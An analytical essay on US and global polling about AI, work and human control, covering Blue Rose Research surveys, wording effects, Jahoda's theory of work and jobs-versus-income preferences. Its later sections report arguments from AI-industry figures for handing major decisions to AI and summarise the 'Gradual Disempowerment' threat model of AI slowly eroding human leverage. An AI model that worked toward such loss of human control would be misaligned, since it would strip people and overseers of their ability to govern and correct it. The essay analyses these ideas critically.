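Blue Rose Research's slides do not support the charge that it primed respondents by presenting the economy as "already rigged for the elite" before measuring their views, and then counted their agreement as a finding. Blue Rose asked which of two opposing statements came closer to people's view. 64% chose the one saying that things in America are rigged for the elite, and 26% chose the one saying that things are mostly fair and hard work pays off. The question did not mention AI. Blue Rose asked it in a December 2025 survey and asked the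 questions on AI, jobs and profits in March 2026 surveys, so it could not have influenced those answers unless Blue Rose asked it again.

ITIF has a better case against the commentary. Blue Rose claims in its slides that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat", but no question in the slides asks people whether they connect the two. Blue Rose made that connection itself by combining answers to separate questions, in some cases from different people.

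ITIF considers its most serious charge to be the one about a political advert. The script claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, then offers guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires. It cites no source for the projection, and ITIF says mainstream research on jobs comes nowhere near it. Blue Rose included the advert in a message test of more than 1,000 videos, an experiment that showed videos to randomly chosen people and measured whether their support for Democrats changed. A false premise in the advert does not distort the answers to questions asked elsewhere, but it does show that the firm was looking for arguments that win votes, which is a reason for caution about the results it chooses to headline.

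Criticism also came from the left. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, finds Blue Rose's questions more interesting than the answers, because the questions assume that unemployment caused by AI needs new policies. Even when a poll's options are balanced, the pollster chooses which ones to include.

The November questions have a different problem from the one ITIF found in March. A phrase such as "a world run by superintelligent AI" mentions a loss and no gain, though it does not blame corporations. A booster would describe the same future as one where nobody is poor and a wise system prevents wars, and both descriptions could be accurate.

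A 2023 experiment gives a rough idea of how much a fairer description might change the results. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support for a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked 2,444 US adults a similar question. It wrote that "some" technology leaders backed the pause, where one YouGov version had said more than 1,000, and added that other leaders disagreed. It found 51% in support and 25% opposed. If more neutral wording cut Blue Rose's figures by the same 7 to 10 points, a majority of 55% to 58% would still oppose a world without work, and 48% to 51% would push the button.

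That calculation is only illustrative. One of YouGov's versions also mentioned the opposing view and still got 60%, so part of the difference may have come from the two organisations' samples.

Wording can also increase support. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from two progressive lawmakers that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. That support is 10 points higher than the share who would push Blue Rose's button, even though the ban would be permanent. The bill promised a new regulator and clear rules, which may sound more responsible than a button. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls and found majorities of 55%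 to 77% saying that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. That 22-point spread is ten times the margin of error in a poll of 2,000.

The Institute for Family Studies (2026) tried to write every question in its survey as neutrally as possible and still found that Americans disliked AI and AI companies. The institute also campaigns on AI policy. It has opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws and endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. But several respondents complained in the comments that the survey was biased in favour of the industry, so the wording probably did not lead them towards anti-AI answers.

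### Opinions formed on the spot

Few people had considered whether they wanted a world without work before a pollster asked, but they can still give an answer. In an experiment published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and about a third gave an opinion on it. Survey researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that questions about advanced AI could produce them, because the topic is complicated and new to most people.

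Opinions formed on the spot often change with small changes in the question. When Blue Rose asked early in 2026 about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked "generally speaking" about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Pessimism barely moved while optimism more than doubled, so the pessimists seem to have had firm views and many of the others did not. The gap was even wider between two polls in 2023. Only 9% of Americans told Monmouth University that AI would do more good than harm, compared with 48% in Rethink's survey a couple of months later. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink offered more answer options between good and harm.

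Another sign is that answers barely differ between very different questions. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, between 48% and 56% of people with low AI knowledge called each of 12 reasons against building advanced AI a good one, including human extinction (48%) and mass unemployment (53%). Among people with high AI knowledge, the range was 66% to 79%, and extinction ranked first. Across all adults, 23% called potential human extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, but others were probably confused by having to rate reasons for not doing something.

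The same survey asked people to rate several approaches to regulation. The three most popular were heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software, even though governments test drugs before sale and mostly leave software alone. This may be acquiescence bias again, with people agreeing with whatever sounded sensible.

People who are both hopeful and fearful about AI may still hold real opinions about it. A University of Wisconsin survey, *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), found that 45.4% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% thought it would make life worse. In the same survey, 59.4% agreed that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed".

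People may also hold an opinion without caring much about it. Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen more than any other in the previous year. In 2023, 72% of Rethink's respondents said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Lakshya Jain, pollster for the online magazine The Argument, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly.

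Some answers may not reflect real opinions. Blue Rose's surveys for the March report used online panels, and Pew Research Center (2026) reported in August that the usual checks on online surveys, such as flagging people who finish too fast, miss most bogus respondents. But bogus answers probably did not create the majorities, because random clicking pulls a lopsided result towards an even split.

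These problems cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the direction of opinion. If people had no real view about a world without work, polls by different firms with different wordings should sometimes find a majority in favour of one. Polls on related subjects, such as the pace of AI, do not show that kind of reversal. The answers cannot show how firm the opposition is. Blue Rose could have tested that by showing half of its respondents the best argument for each future before asking.

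### Nozick's machine and the pull of the present

Even firm opposition can have a poor reason behind it, such as status quo bias, which is a preference for the present state of things because it is the present one. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated this bias in 1988 by asking people how they would invest an inheritance. People were more likely to choose a particular investment when the money was already in it than when the inheritance came as cash, although the options were otherwise the same. People asked about an AI future must compare the world they know with one they have never seen, so some of the 65% may simply be choosing the familiar one.

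Robert Nozick raised the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining an "experience machine" that could give a person any experience they wanted. People using it would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, which would mean they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. He suggested that people want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than one humans have made.

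Nozick's "result machine" fits the AI future better than his more famous experience machine, because boosters do not propose to put anyone in a tank, and the cures and friends in an abundant future would be real. The result machine would produce in the world any result that its user would have produced, so a person could have a novel written or a disease cured without doing anything. Nozick thought people would find this disturbing too, because the machines would be living their lives for them. He suggested that we may want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality". Teslo's objection to the AI future is similar.

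For decades, philosophers took people's refusal to plug into an experience machine as a strong argument against the view that only experiences matter. Felipe De Brigard suspected that the refusal came partly from status quo bias. In an experiment published in 2010, he told students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could either leave or forget the news and stay. If contact with reality mattered most to them, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave.

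De Brigard asked people to imagine that a machine had simulated their lives so far, and to choose between staying in it and returning to reality. When he said nothing specific about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told another group that they were really in a maximum security prison, 87% stayed. About half of a third group stayed even though he told them they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real.

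Dan Weijers objected in 2014 that this only replaced one status quo with another, because for someone who learns they have been in the machine, the machine is the status quo. Weijers first gave students a version of Nozick's original question, and 84% refused to plug in, but many gave reasons that Nozick had tried to rule out, such as the machine breaking down or other people needing them. He then wrote a version with no status quo, in which a stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and had most of his happiest moments there. Participants judged whether reality or the machine would be best for the stranger for the rest of his life, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine always worked. Just over half chose the machine.

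The studies used students, and De Brigard's sample was small. But they show that an 84% refusal rate can shrink to a near-even split once the question no longer favours the present and people ignore side issues. The 65% who oppose a world without work could in principle shrink in the same way, and the 20% who welcome it could grow. Nobody knows whether they would, because Blue Rose asked people only about leaving the world they live in.

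People seem less willing to accept AI where it has already arrived, which is a reason to doubt that they dislike an AI future only because it is new. Young adults use AI more than older ones and have grown more negative about it. The Argument found that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

### Asking the question in reverse

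A reversed question would place the respondent in the promised future. Suppose it is 2060. AI does nearly all the work, everyone has a good income, and AI systems make the major decisions. A vote will decide whether to return to the jobs, wages and human governments of 2026. Would you vote to return?

Pollsters could put Blue Rose's question to a random half of a sample and this reversed version to the other half. Excluding people who were unsure, 24% of Blue Rose's respondents (20 of every 85) welcomed a world without work. Call that share *p*, and the share who would stay in the AI world in the reversed version *q*. If the starting point makes no difference, *p* and *q* should match, apart from chance. If people favour the world they start in, *q* will be higher. If that preference is equally strong in both directions, the average of *p* and *q* estimates the share who would choose the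 AI world if their starting point had no effect.

With *p* at 24%, that average reaches 50% only if *q* is at least 76%. For status quo bias alone to account for the majority against a world without work, about three-quarters of people in the imagined 2060 would have to refuse to go back. If only 40% refused, the average would be 32%, and most people would still prefer a world with jobs. (The November questions on work and on AI rule were separate, so a real test would need to use the same description of the future in both halves.)

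Like De Brigard's question, the reversed one is flawed because it changes more than the starting point. If AI had cured cancer by 2060, a vote to return might mean death for people the cure had saved. If the cures stayed either way, the question would no longer reverse the choice that boosters offer. Losing something also tends to hurt people more than never having had it.

Weijers's approach avoids some of this by removing the starting point. A pollster could describe two countries and ask which would be better for a child to grow up in. In the first, people do the work and make the major decisions. In the second, AI does both, and nobody is poor. The pollster could then give random groups different versions of the medical facts:

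- No mention of cures. This measures how attractive the social arrangements are by themselves.
- Only the AI country can prevent cancer and Alzheimer's. Any rise in support over the version without cures measures how much the cures are worth to people, which is the trade-off that neither Blue Rose's headline results nor the Future of Life Institute's ratings capture.
- Both countries can prevent them. Comparing this with the previous version shows how much support for the AI country depends on it being the only one with the cures.

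Half of each group could read that humans in the second country still make the major decisions, which would separate the dislike of losing work from the dislike of losing control. A sample of 12,000, the same size as Blue Rose's survey on paid work, would put 2,000 people in each of the six resulting versions, with a margin of error of about 2 points for each figure and 3 for the difference between any two.

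The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another check, the "reversal test", in 2006. People who think it would be bad to increase something are asked whether it would be good to reduce it. If they reject both, they should explain why the present amount is the best one. To apply the test to work, a pollster would ask about a longer working week, a slightly shorter one, a two-day week and no work at all. Many people who reject a future without work would probably welcome a thirty-hour week. Their answer to Blue Rose would then reflect a view about how much work is good for people, rather than bias or a wish to keep things as they are.

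Bostrom and Ord also accept that some reasons for staying put are good. Making a change can cause harm, and some changes risk harm that is hard to undo. A person might think the AI country would be better for a child and still vote against their own country becoming like it, because they think millions of people would lose their jobs in the transition and nobody could take power back from the AI if the promise failed. The two-country question leaves out the transition, so pollsters would need to ask the forward question as well.

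## Why do many people say no to a world without work?

One explanation for why 65% oppose a world without work is that a job gives people more than money. Teslo points out that "job loss" sounds like a problem of income, but work also provides agency, status, belonging and a sense of control. She argues that people who fear losing a job therefore also fear losing the role through which they see themselves.

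A universal basic income would replace the wage from a job but not the status, company and routine. Someone who exchanged a job for a payment of the same size would therefore be worse off unless they could find those things elsewhere. Few people deny that jobs supply them, but people disagree about how easy they would be to get without a job.

### What the unemployed of Marienthal lost

The argument goes back to Marie Jahoda, an Austrian social psychologist. In the winter of 1931–32 she, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile mill had closed. Nobody had a job in about three-quarters of the families. People had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. Women who had lost jobs at the mill coped better with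 the empty hours because running a household still gave them things to do at set times.

Jahoda set out her theory most fully in *Employment and Unemployment*, a book from 1982. The manifest function of a job, the one people seek, is to earn a living. She also described latent functions, which people get from a job without looking for them:

- a structure for the day
- regular contact with people outside the family
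- a share in goals that nobody could reach alone
- status and identity
- regular activity

Jahoda accepted that clubs, churches and volunteering supply some of these. But she thought employment was the only modern institution that supplies them all and also makes people turn up, because they need the money. If she is right, voluntary activities would be a weak substitute for work even when they are more enjoyable, because people can skip them.

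Marienthal can't show whether losing work is harmful apart from losing income, since its families had lost most of their income as well as their jobs. David Fryer, a British psychologist, argued in the 1980s that poverty and insecurity cause much of the harm, because people without money cannot plan their lives. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some people money and others a job that pays the same amount.

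In an experiment reported in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh to paid work, cash of the same value, or a control group. Work improved psychological well-being much more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This strongly supports Jahoda's argument. But people in the camps had few other ways to fill their time, whereas AI boosters promise a future with plenty to do.

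Marienthal later became a test site for a jobs guarantee, a policy under which the government offers paid work to anyone who wants it. From 2020, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the municipality that includes the village. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Participants also gained income, so work alone may not explain the improvement.

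### What Americans say about work

In the largest survey on the subject, Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, reports that most did not welcome the chance to do whatever interested them instead. Younger people and people who did not vote in 2024 were more positive, but fewer than 30% of either group thought such a world would be good. Respondents strongly supported the idea that jobs provide dignity and purpose.

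*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (October 2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports similar attitudes. It found that 70% of workers call paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, 81% to their role in their family, and 64% to their identity. That family ranks highest suggests that people value a job partly because it lets them provide for others. A government income might not replace that, even if it paid the same bills.

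In the same survey, 65% of adults agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could agree without expecting AI to make work less meaningful, and the statement is close to true by definition. Agree/disagree questions can also produce acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

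The survey's other answers suggest that people were imagining fewer and worse jobs, rather than the leisure and plenty that AI's boosters promise. Of all adults, 83% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 62% expected most available jobs to be dull. Someone who expects this may reject "a world without work" because it sounds poor, and may never have considered a rich one.

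An earlier Elon survey asked 1,505 adults to choose between two statements, which reduces the effect of people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI would undermine purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks, while 36% thought it would let people find more purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. The choice was uneven because the first statement described the loss of most tasks and the second only the loss of most routine ones.

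People also seem to worry more about other people's sense of purpose than about their own. In that survey, 46% of adults were not confident that most people would keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances, while 15% were confident. Among people who use chatbots, only 5% said AI often made them feel useless, and 7% said it made them feel obsolete. These low numbers do not prove the fear wrong, because using a chatbot for help with emails may reveal little about how people would feel if AI took their job.

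King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports a similar worry about the next generation in an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in Britain. Of those surveyed, 42% thought AI would leave young people worse off than their parents' generation in having fulfilling and meaningful work, and 16% thought it would leave them better off. Workers were more hopeful about partial automation. If AI took over only the routine parts of their job, 74% thought they would gain something, such as new skills, shorter hours or more meaningful tasks. But among workers without a higher education qualification, 35% expected to gain nothing, twice the share among graduates.

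When people can answer in their own words, many suggest other kinds of work. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked US voters what people should do to earn a living and feel they have a purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Nearly 1,000 answered. *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) reports that the most common theme was work that depends on human contact, such as nursing, teaching and therapy, while Republicans most often named skilled trades. The question encouraged such answers by mentioning earning a living, but many respondents seem to have imagined a future in which machines do some jobs and people move to others, rather than one in which people have nothing useful left to do.

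### A guaranteed job or a guaranteed income

Ramamurti reports that the 12,000 also preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. Younger and older people leaned towards guaranteed jobs, while middle-aged people were more evenly split, which he suggests may be because more of them are working. Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs, while people who had voted for both Biden and Harris were more inclined to basic income.

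In March 2026 Blue Rose Research asked another 6,594 people how the government should protect Americans from job losses caused by AI. Of these, 54% chose creating good-paying jobs, 17% chose direct income support, 15% wanted no intervention and 14% were unsure. Teslo cites this poll as a sign that people want more from work than a wage. But one option offered "good-paying jobs" and the other offered enough cash for people to "meet their basic needs". Someone who cared only about money would also choose the job, so the result cannot show how much people value work for its own sake.

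In a global survey, the two options differed less obviously in income, but the jobs option had another advantage. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in *TIME*, reported that 52% of respondents would rather live in a world of guaranteed jobs and 39% in one of guaranteed income. The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran the survey with the Windfall Trust and published the results in *Built on Shared Knowledge*. The survey's "Guaranteed Jobs Society" came with shorter hours and better working conditions, so some of the 52% were choosing more free time as well as a job.

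The survey covered 1,041 people in 64 countries, but its organisers recruited them online, two-thirds were under 35, and the sample does not represent any country. The few North Americans in it were almost evenly divided. Across the whole sample, most people who were struggling financially still preferred the jobs, but those who also disliked their current job split about evenly.

Basic income gets more support when a poll does not mention jobs. In an older Gallup poll, 48% of Americans supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and 52% opposed it. The three polls are consistent if many people find a guaranteed income acceptable but see it as second best.

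| Poll | Jobs option | Income option | Chose jobs | Chose or supported income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, US | Government ensures good-paying jobs | Cash to meet basic needs | 54% | 17% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 64 countries | Guaranteed jobs, shorter hours, better conditions | Guaranteed income, work no longer central | 52% | 39% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, North Americans only | The same | The same | 47% | 41% |
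| Gallup, US | None | Basic income for workers displaced by AI | – | 48% |

Support for basic income may also grow as the threat to jobs comes closer. *They’re Coming for You!* (Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson, 2023) found that Americans who expected machines to take their own jobs were more likely to support basic income, although the pattern varied considerably by party. People who prefer guaranteed jobs while they are safely employed might change their minds after a long time without work.

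### The case for a life without work

Many people dislike the jobs they have. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked respondents what makes a job good and whether theirs met that standard, only 27% said it did. Two-thirds said their job made a meaningful contribution to the world, so a job can feel worthwhile and still fall short of that standard. The nonprofit thinks people are defending what jobs should provide, rather than the jobs they have.

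*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling organisation More in Common ran it in June and July 2026 with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. The survey asked workers whether they would quit for a guaranteed income worth 60% of their pay, with their benefits preserved, and then raised the offer in steps of 10 points up to 120%. A slight majority said they would quit for 80% or less, and about three-quarters for 100% or less. Jacobs emphasises the 20% who refused even 120%. That share was about the same among people on low and high incomes.

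Jacobs models the choice with an equation. Let *M* be a worker's pay, *N*ᴡ everything else the job gives them, *N*ₒ what they would get from life outside it, and *α* the value of an extra unit of money. The smallest payment *T* that would persuade them to leave is

*T* = *M* + (*N*ᴡ − *N*ₒ) / *α*

*T* is higher than the worker's pay if the job, apart from pay, offers more than life outside it, and lower if it offers less. The median answer was 80% of pay, even including the people who refused every offer. The equation implies that the median worker would give up a fifth of their pay to leave, because the job's status, company and purpose do not make up for its burdens. On a salary of $60,000, that is $12,000 a year.

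That is a serious problem for Teslo's argument, though some workers may have accepted less money in return for certainty. People who thought AI was likely to take their job accepted lower offers, which fits that explanation. But Jacobs notes that general pessimism could produce the same pattern.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what they value most in a job, and found that 26% put pay and benefits first and 74% put purpose, community or status first. The 74% is inflated because about 2,000 of the 6,224 workers classified gave equal top marks to two or three of these, and Jacobs assigned any tie between pay and another value to the other value. Workers who most valued purpose were still more likely to refuse every offer (23%) than those who most valued pay (14%). After adjusting for people who refused, Jacobs estimates that the purpose group wanted about 6 percentage points more of their salary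 to leave, or roughly $3,500 a year on a $60,000 salary. American workers were the most likely of the four nationalities to put pay first, at 38%, so loss of purpose may explain less of the opposition in the United States than elsewhere.

Many retired people live well without a job, which also challenges the view that everyone needs one. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with life when they retired, although their days and incomes hardly changed. Their study suggests that retirement helped by freeing people from the expectation that they should be working. If the shame of being out of work causes much of the unhappiness, that unhappiness might fade in a world where nobody works. But in Marienthal, nearly everyone was unemployed and people still became listless, though poverty may have contributed.

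Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* uses 18th-century aristocrats as an example of life without jobs. They did not look to work for meaning, and lived largely through their relationships and standing at court. The example shows that people can build a demanding social life without employment. But aristocrats also had wealth, land, influence and people working for them, while someone living on a monthly government payment would have the leisure without that power.

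The Irish philosopher John Danaher makes a more radical case in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that work is bad for most people in ways that finding a better employer cannot fix. Employers control much of their workers' lives, the rewards are very unequal, and jobs take up time outside working hours because people spend evenings recovering or preparing for the next day. On this view, people are attached to their jobs partly because society offers them little else.

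Danaher does not think that leisure solves everything, and he worries that automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world. This is close to Nozick's complaint about the result machine. Danaher proposes a life built around games, broadly defined to include sport, crafts and invented worlds. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A chess player develops real skill and friendships even though a computer plays better. Judged by Jahoda's list, a serious chess club provides almost everything that a job does, but its members don't have to turn up.

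Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He distinguishes a world in which machines do all the jobs from one in which they also remove the reasons for most other activities. In the second, a pill keeps people fit without exercise, and a robot may raise a child better than its parents can. Even there, he argues, people could have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and challenges they set themselves. They would also have purposes that depend on other people, such as keeping up a family tradition for a grandmother who wants them, not a robot, to do it.

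These books show that a good life without necessary work is possible, but not that most people would manage to live one. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes the common reply that people can find the benefits of work elsewhere, often in better activities, but is concerned with the transition. A 50-year-old who has spent decades building an identity around a trade may not find a new one in a hobby such as chess, even if their grandchildren grow up finding the idea of a job strange.

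### Leisure or dependence?

Some people may dislike the thought of not working so much that they would turn down a life of leisure even with a private fortune. Others would gladly live on a private fortune but not on a government payment, because they don't want to depend on money that somebody else controls. The phrase "a world without work" combines the two objections, so the 65% could include any mixture of these people.

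In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, roughly seven in ten workers say they would continue to work if they had enough money to live comfortably for the rest of their lives, although the question does not mention the state. Three-quarters of people in Jacobs's survey would quit their job for their full pay, but the two results can be consistent, since someone can want to leave a job and still want to work. Jacobs also asked people how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income. Among those who most valued status, 55% would look for another job, start a business or do similar work, and 57% of those who most valued purpose would volunteer or care for others. Among those who worked mainly for the pay, 79% chose leisure or travel.

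Dependence can mean two things. One is vulnerability, because whoever pays the income can reduce it. Jacobin's *Work, Well-Being, and the Prospect of Job Extinction* (2025) raises a political version of this worry, that workers would lose the power to resist if work disappeared. In Elon's October survey, only 11% of workers were highly confident that government agencies would help if AI affected their jobs. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Perrigo, reads the preference for jobs as a sign that people trust their own ability to get ahead through work more than they trust an AI economy to provide a good, stable income.

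The other problem is receiving without giving anything back. A jobs guarantee removes this problem but leaves people just as vulnerable, since the government could end the programme. Ramamurti's respondents still preferred the guarantee, which suggests that they object to unearned income more than to relying on the state. The Collective Intelligence Project's results only partly fit that reading. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of its respondents chose free public services and 10% chose cash. Free public services are unearned too, so the objection may be specific to money.

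People may also object to what others would do with their leisure. Respondents in that survey voted on each other's reasons, including the claim that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence". In Indonesia 75% agreed, but only 10% of Buddhists did. The reasons for preferring income divided people less. One respondent wrote that "people can do meaningful things without having to work just to survive", and 62% agreed.

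A survey could separate these motives by keeping the standard of living the same in every version and changing one thing at a time. It would describe a future country where machines can do nearly all the work and everyone lives comfortably. In half of the versions, the money would be a government payment that politicians set each year. In the other half, it would come from investments that each citizen owns and nobody can take away. Each half would then come in three forms, in which people have:

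- no duties
- a 20-hour-a-week job that the government created, although a machine could do it
- unpaid duties that others rely on, such as caring for a neighbour or coaching a team

Each respondent would see one of the six versions, chosen at random, and say whether they would like to live in that country. If support for the versions without duties is much higher when residents own their income than when the government pays them, the opposition is largely about vulnerability. If support rises when residents have a job and the source of their income stays the same, respondents value work itself. If unpaid duties raise support as much as a job does, Danaher's hopes look realistic, because people want to be needed and do not much mind whether they are paid. A sample of 6,000 would put 1,000 people in each version.

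Pollsters should ask whether each country would be good for most people, as well as whether the respondent would like to live there. A gap between the two answers would show how much of the opposition comes from doubts about what others would do with their time. The survey's weak point is that many respondents won't believe that nobody can take the investments away, so it should ask afterwards whether they believed this and compare the answers of those who did with those who did not.

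## Why do people want humans to keep deciding?

Work gives people leverage as well as purpose, because employers and governments that need workers have to take some notice of what they want. Someone who rejects a world without work may therefore be worried about power. Opposition to AI rule is about as common, since 68% of Blue Rose's respondents wanted humans to make all major decisions. People could give that answer for any of these reasons:

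- AI may decide badly.
- AI may decide well at first, but people who have lost their leverage may later find that nobody needs to listen to them.
- Governing themselves may matter to people even if an AI would do it better.

A long record of good decisions by AI would reassure someone who fears mistakes. It would not reassure someone who fears losing leverage, because AI would have built that record while people still had power. The record would be irrelevant to someone who values self-government for its own sake.

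### Using AI without wanting it in charge

Americans have taken up AI quickly, but few want it to make decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. The survey asked about decisions on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier slot for medical treatment. For each of them, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone, and between 45% and 54% said it should play no part. Others would accept AI as an adviser, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

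The researchers surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. They recruited participants through an online market research company rather than at random, which probably makes the public look friendlier to AI than it is.

Distrust explains only part of the result. In the same survey, 46% of adults had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but fewer than 10% would give it the final say on any one of the decisions. So for each decision, more than a third of adults had confidence in AI but did not choose to let it decide. They may have trusted its aims but doubted its accuracy.

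Confidence in AI also shifted with party. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Donald Trump had returned to the White House between the two surveys, so the confidence question may partly measure confidence in whoever governs AI. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation, including 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. Experience with AI seems to make little difference to worry about it, since 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all adults.

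Quinnipiac's respondents were reluctant to rely on an AI scan reader alone, even a more accurate one. They may prefer human control, or they may think a doctor working with the tool could catch mistakes that either would miss alone. A better question would specify that human control leads to worse results. Suppose the tool misses 2 cancers in every 1,000 scans, and a doctor with the power to overrule it raises the figure to 4. Anyone who still wants the doctor is accepting more missed cancers in return for a human decision.

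### The case for letting AI decide

Insisting on human control can lead to avoidable deaths, and driving is the clearest example. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, according to the World Health Organization. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that in 56.7 million miles of driving its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. Waymo was studying its own cars, and only in a few cities. But if the technology only halved road deaths worldwide, a rule that kept humans at the wheel would mean about 600,000 more deaths a year. Many of those killed would be pedestrians and passengers, so a driver's wish to stay in control affects other people too.

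Some people at AI companies extend this reasoning well beyond cars. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios report by Mills (2026), says they think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Amodei told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that society would need time to adapt. He told CBS the same month that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. A country that kept humans in control might then lose to one that did not.

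Scott Alexander, an influential Silicon Valley blogger, goes further in an essay that Teslo quotes. He would let a godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. An AI that shared people's goals would take account of their wish to govern themselves, and might therefore leave many decisions to them. Anyone who still objects must either doubt that the AI is aligned or think that people who decide only with its permission are not governing themselves. Teslo raises the first objection, asking how anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent.

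The argument from safety works best where people agree on the goal and can count the failures. Nobody wants more crashes, and statisticians can compare crash rates. A parole board has to weigh public safety against a prisoner's claim to a second chance, and no statistic can show whether it weighed them correctly. AI might predict reoffending better than the board, but its prediction would not determine how much risk is acceptable. This may be why some of Rutgers' respondents would accept AI's advice on parole but not let it make the final decision.

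Driving also seems safe to hand over because a legislature could take driverless cars off the road again. That would become harder every year, even though the legislature would keep the legal right to do it. After a generation, few adults would know how to drive, and cities might have changed to suit the cars.

### How people could lose their leverage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how a long series of such choices could end. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover. Their argument runs as follows:

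1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without their labour and thought.
3. When AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
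5. Losses in one system spread to the others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let it replace more.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

The unintended influence people have through working and spending is easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a society without it. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers' pay for over a century. Firms serve consumers because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because they can work.

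Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law without force. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to shoot. Automated police would not refuse, and AI surveillance might stop a protest before it began.

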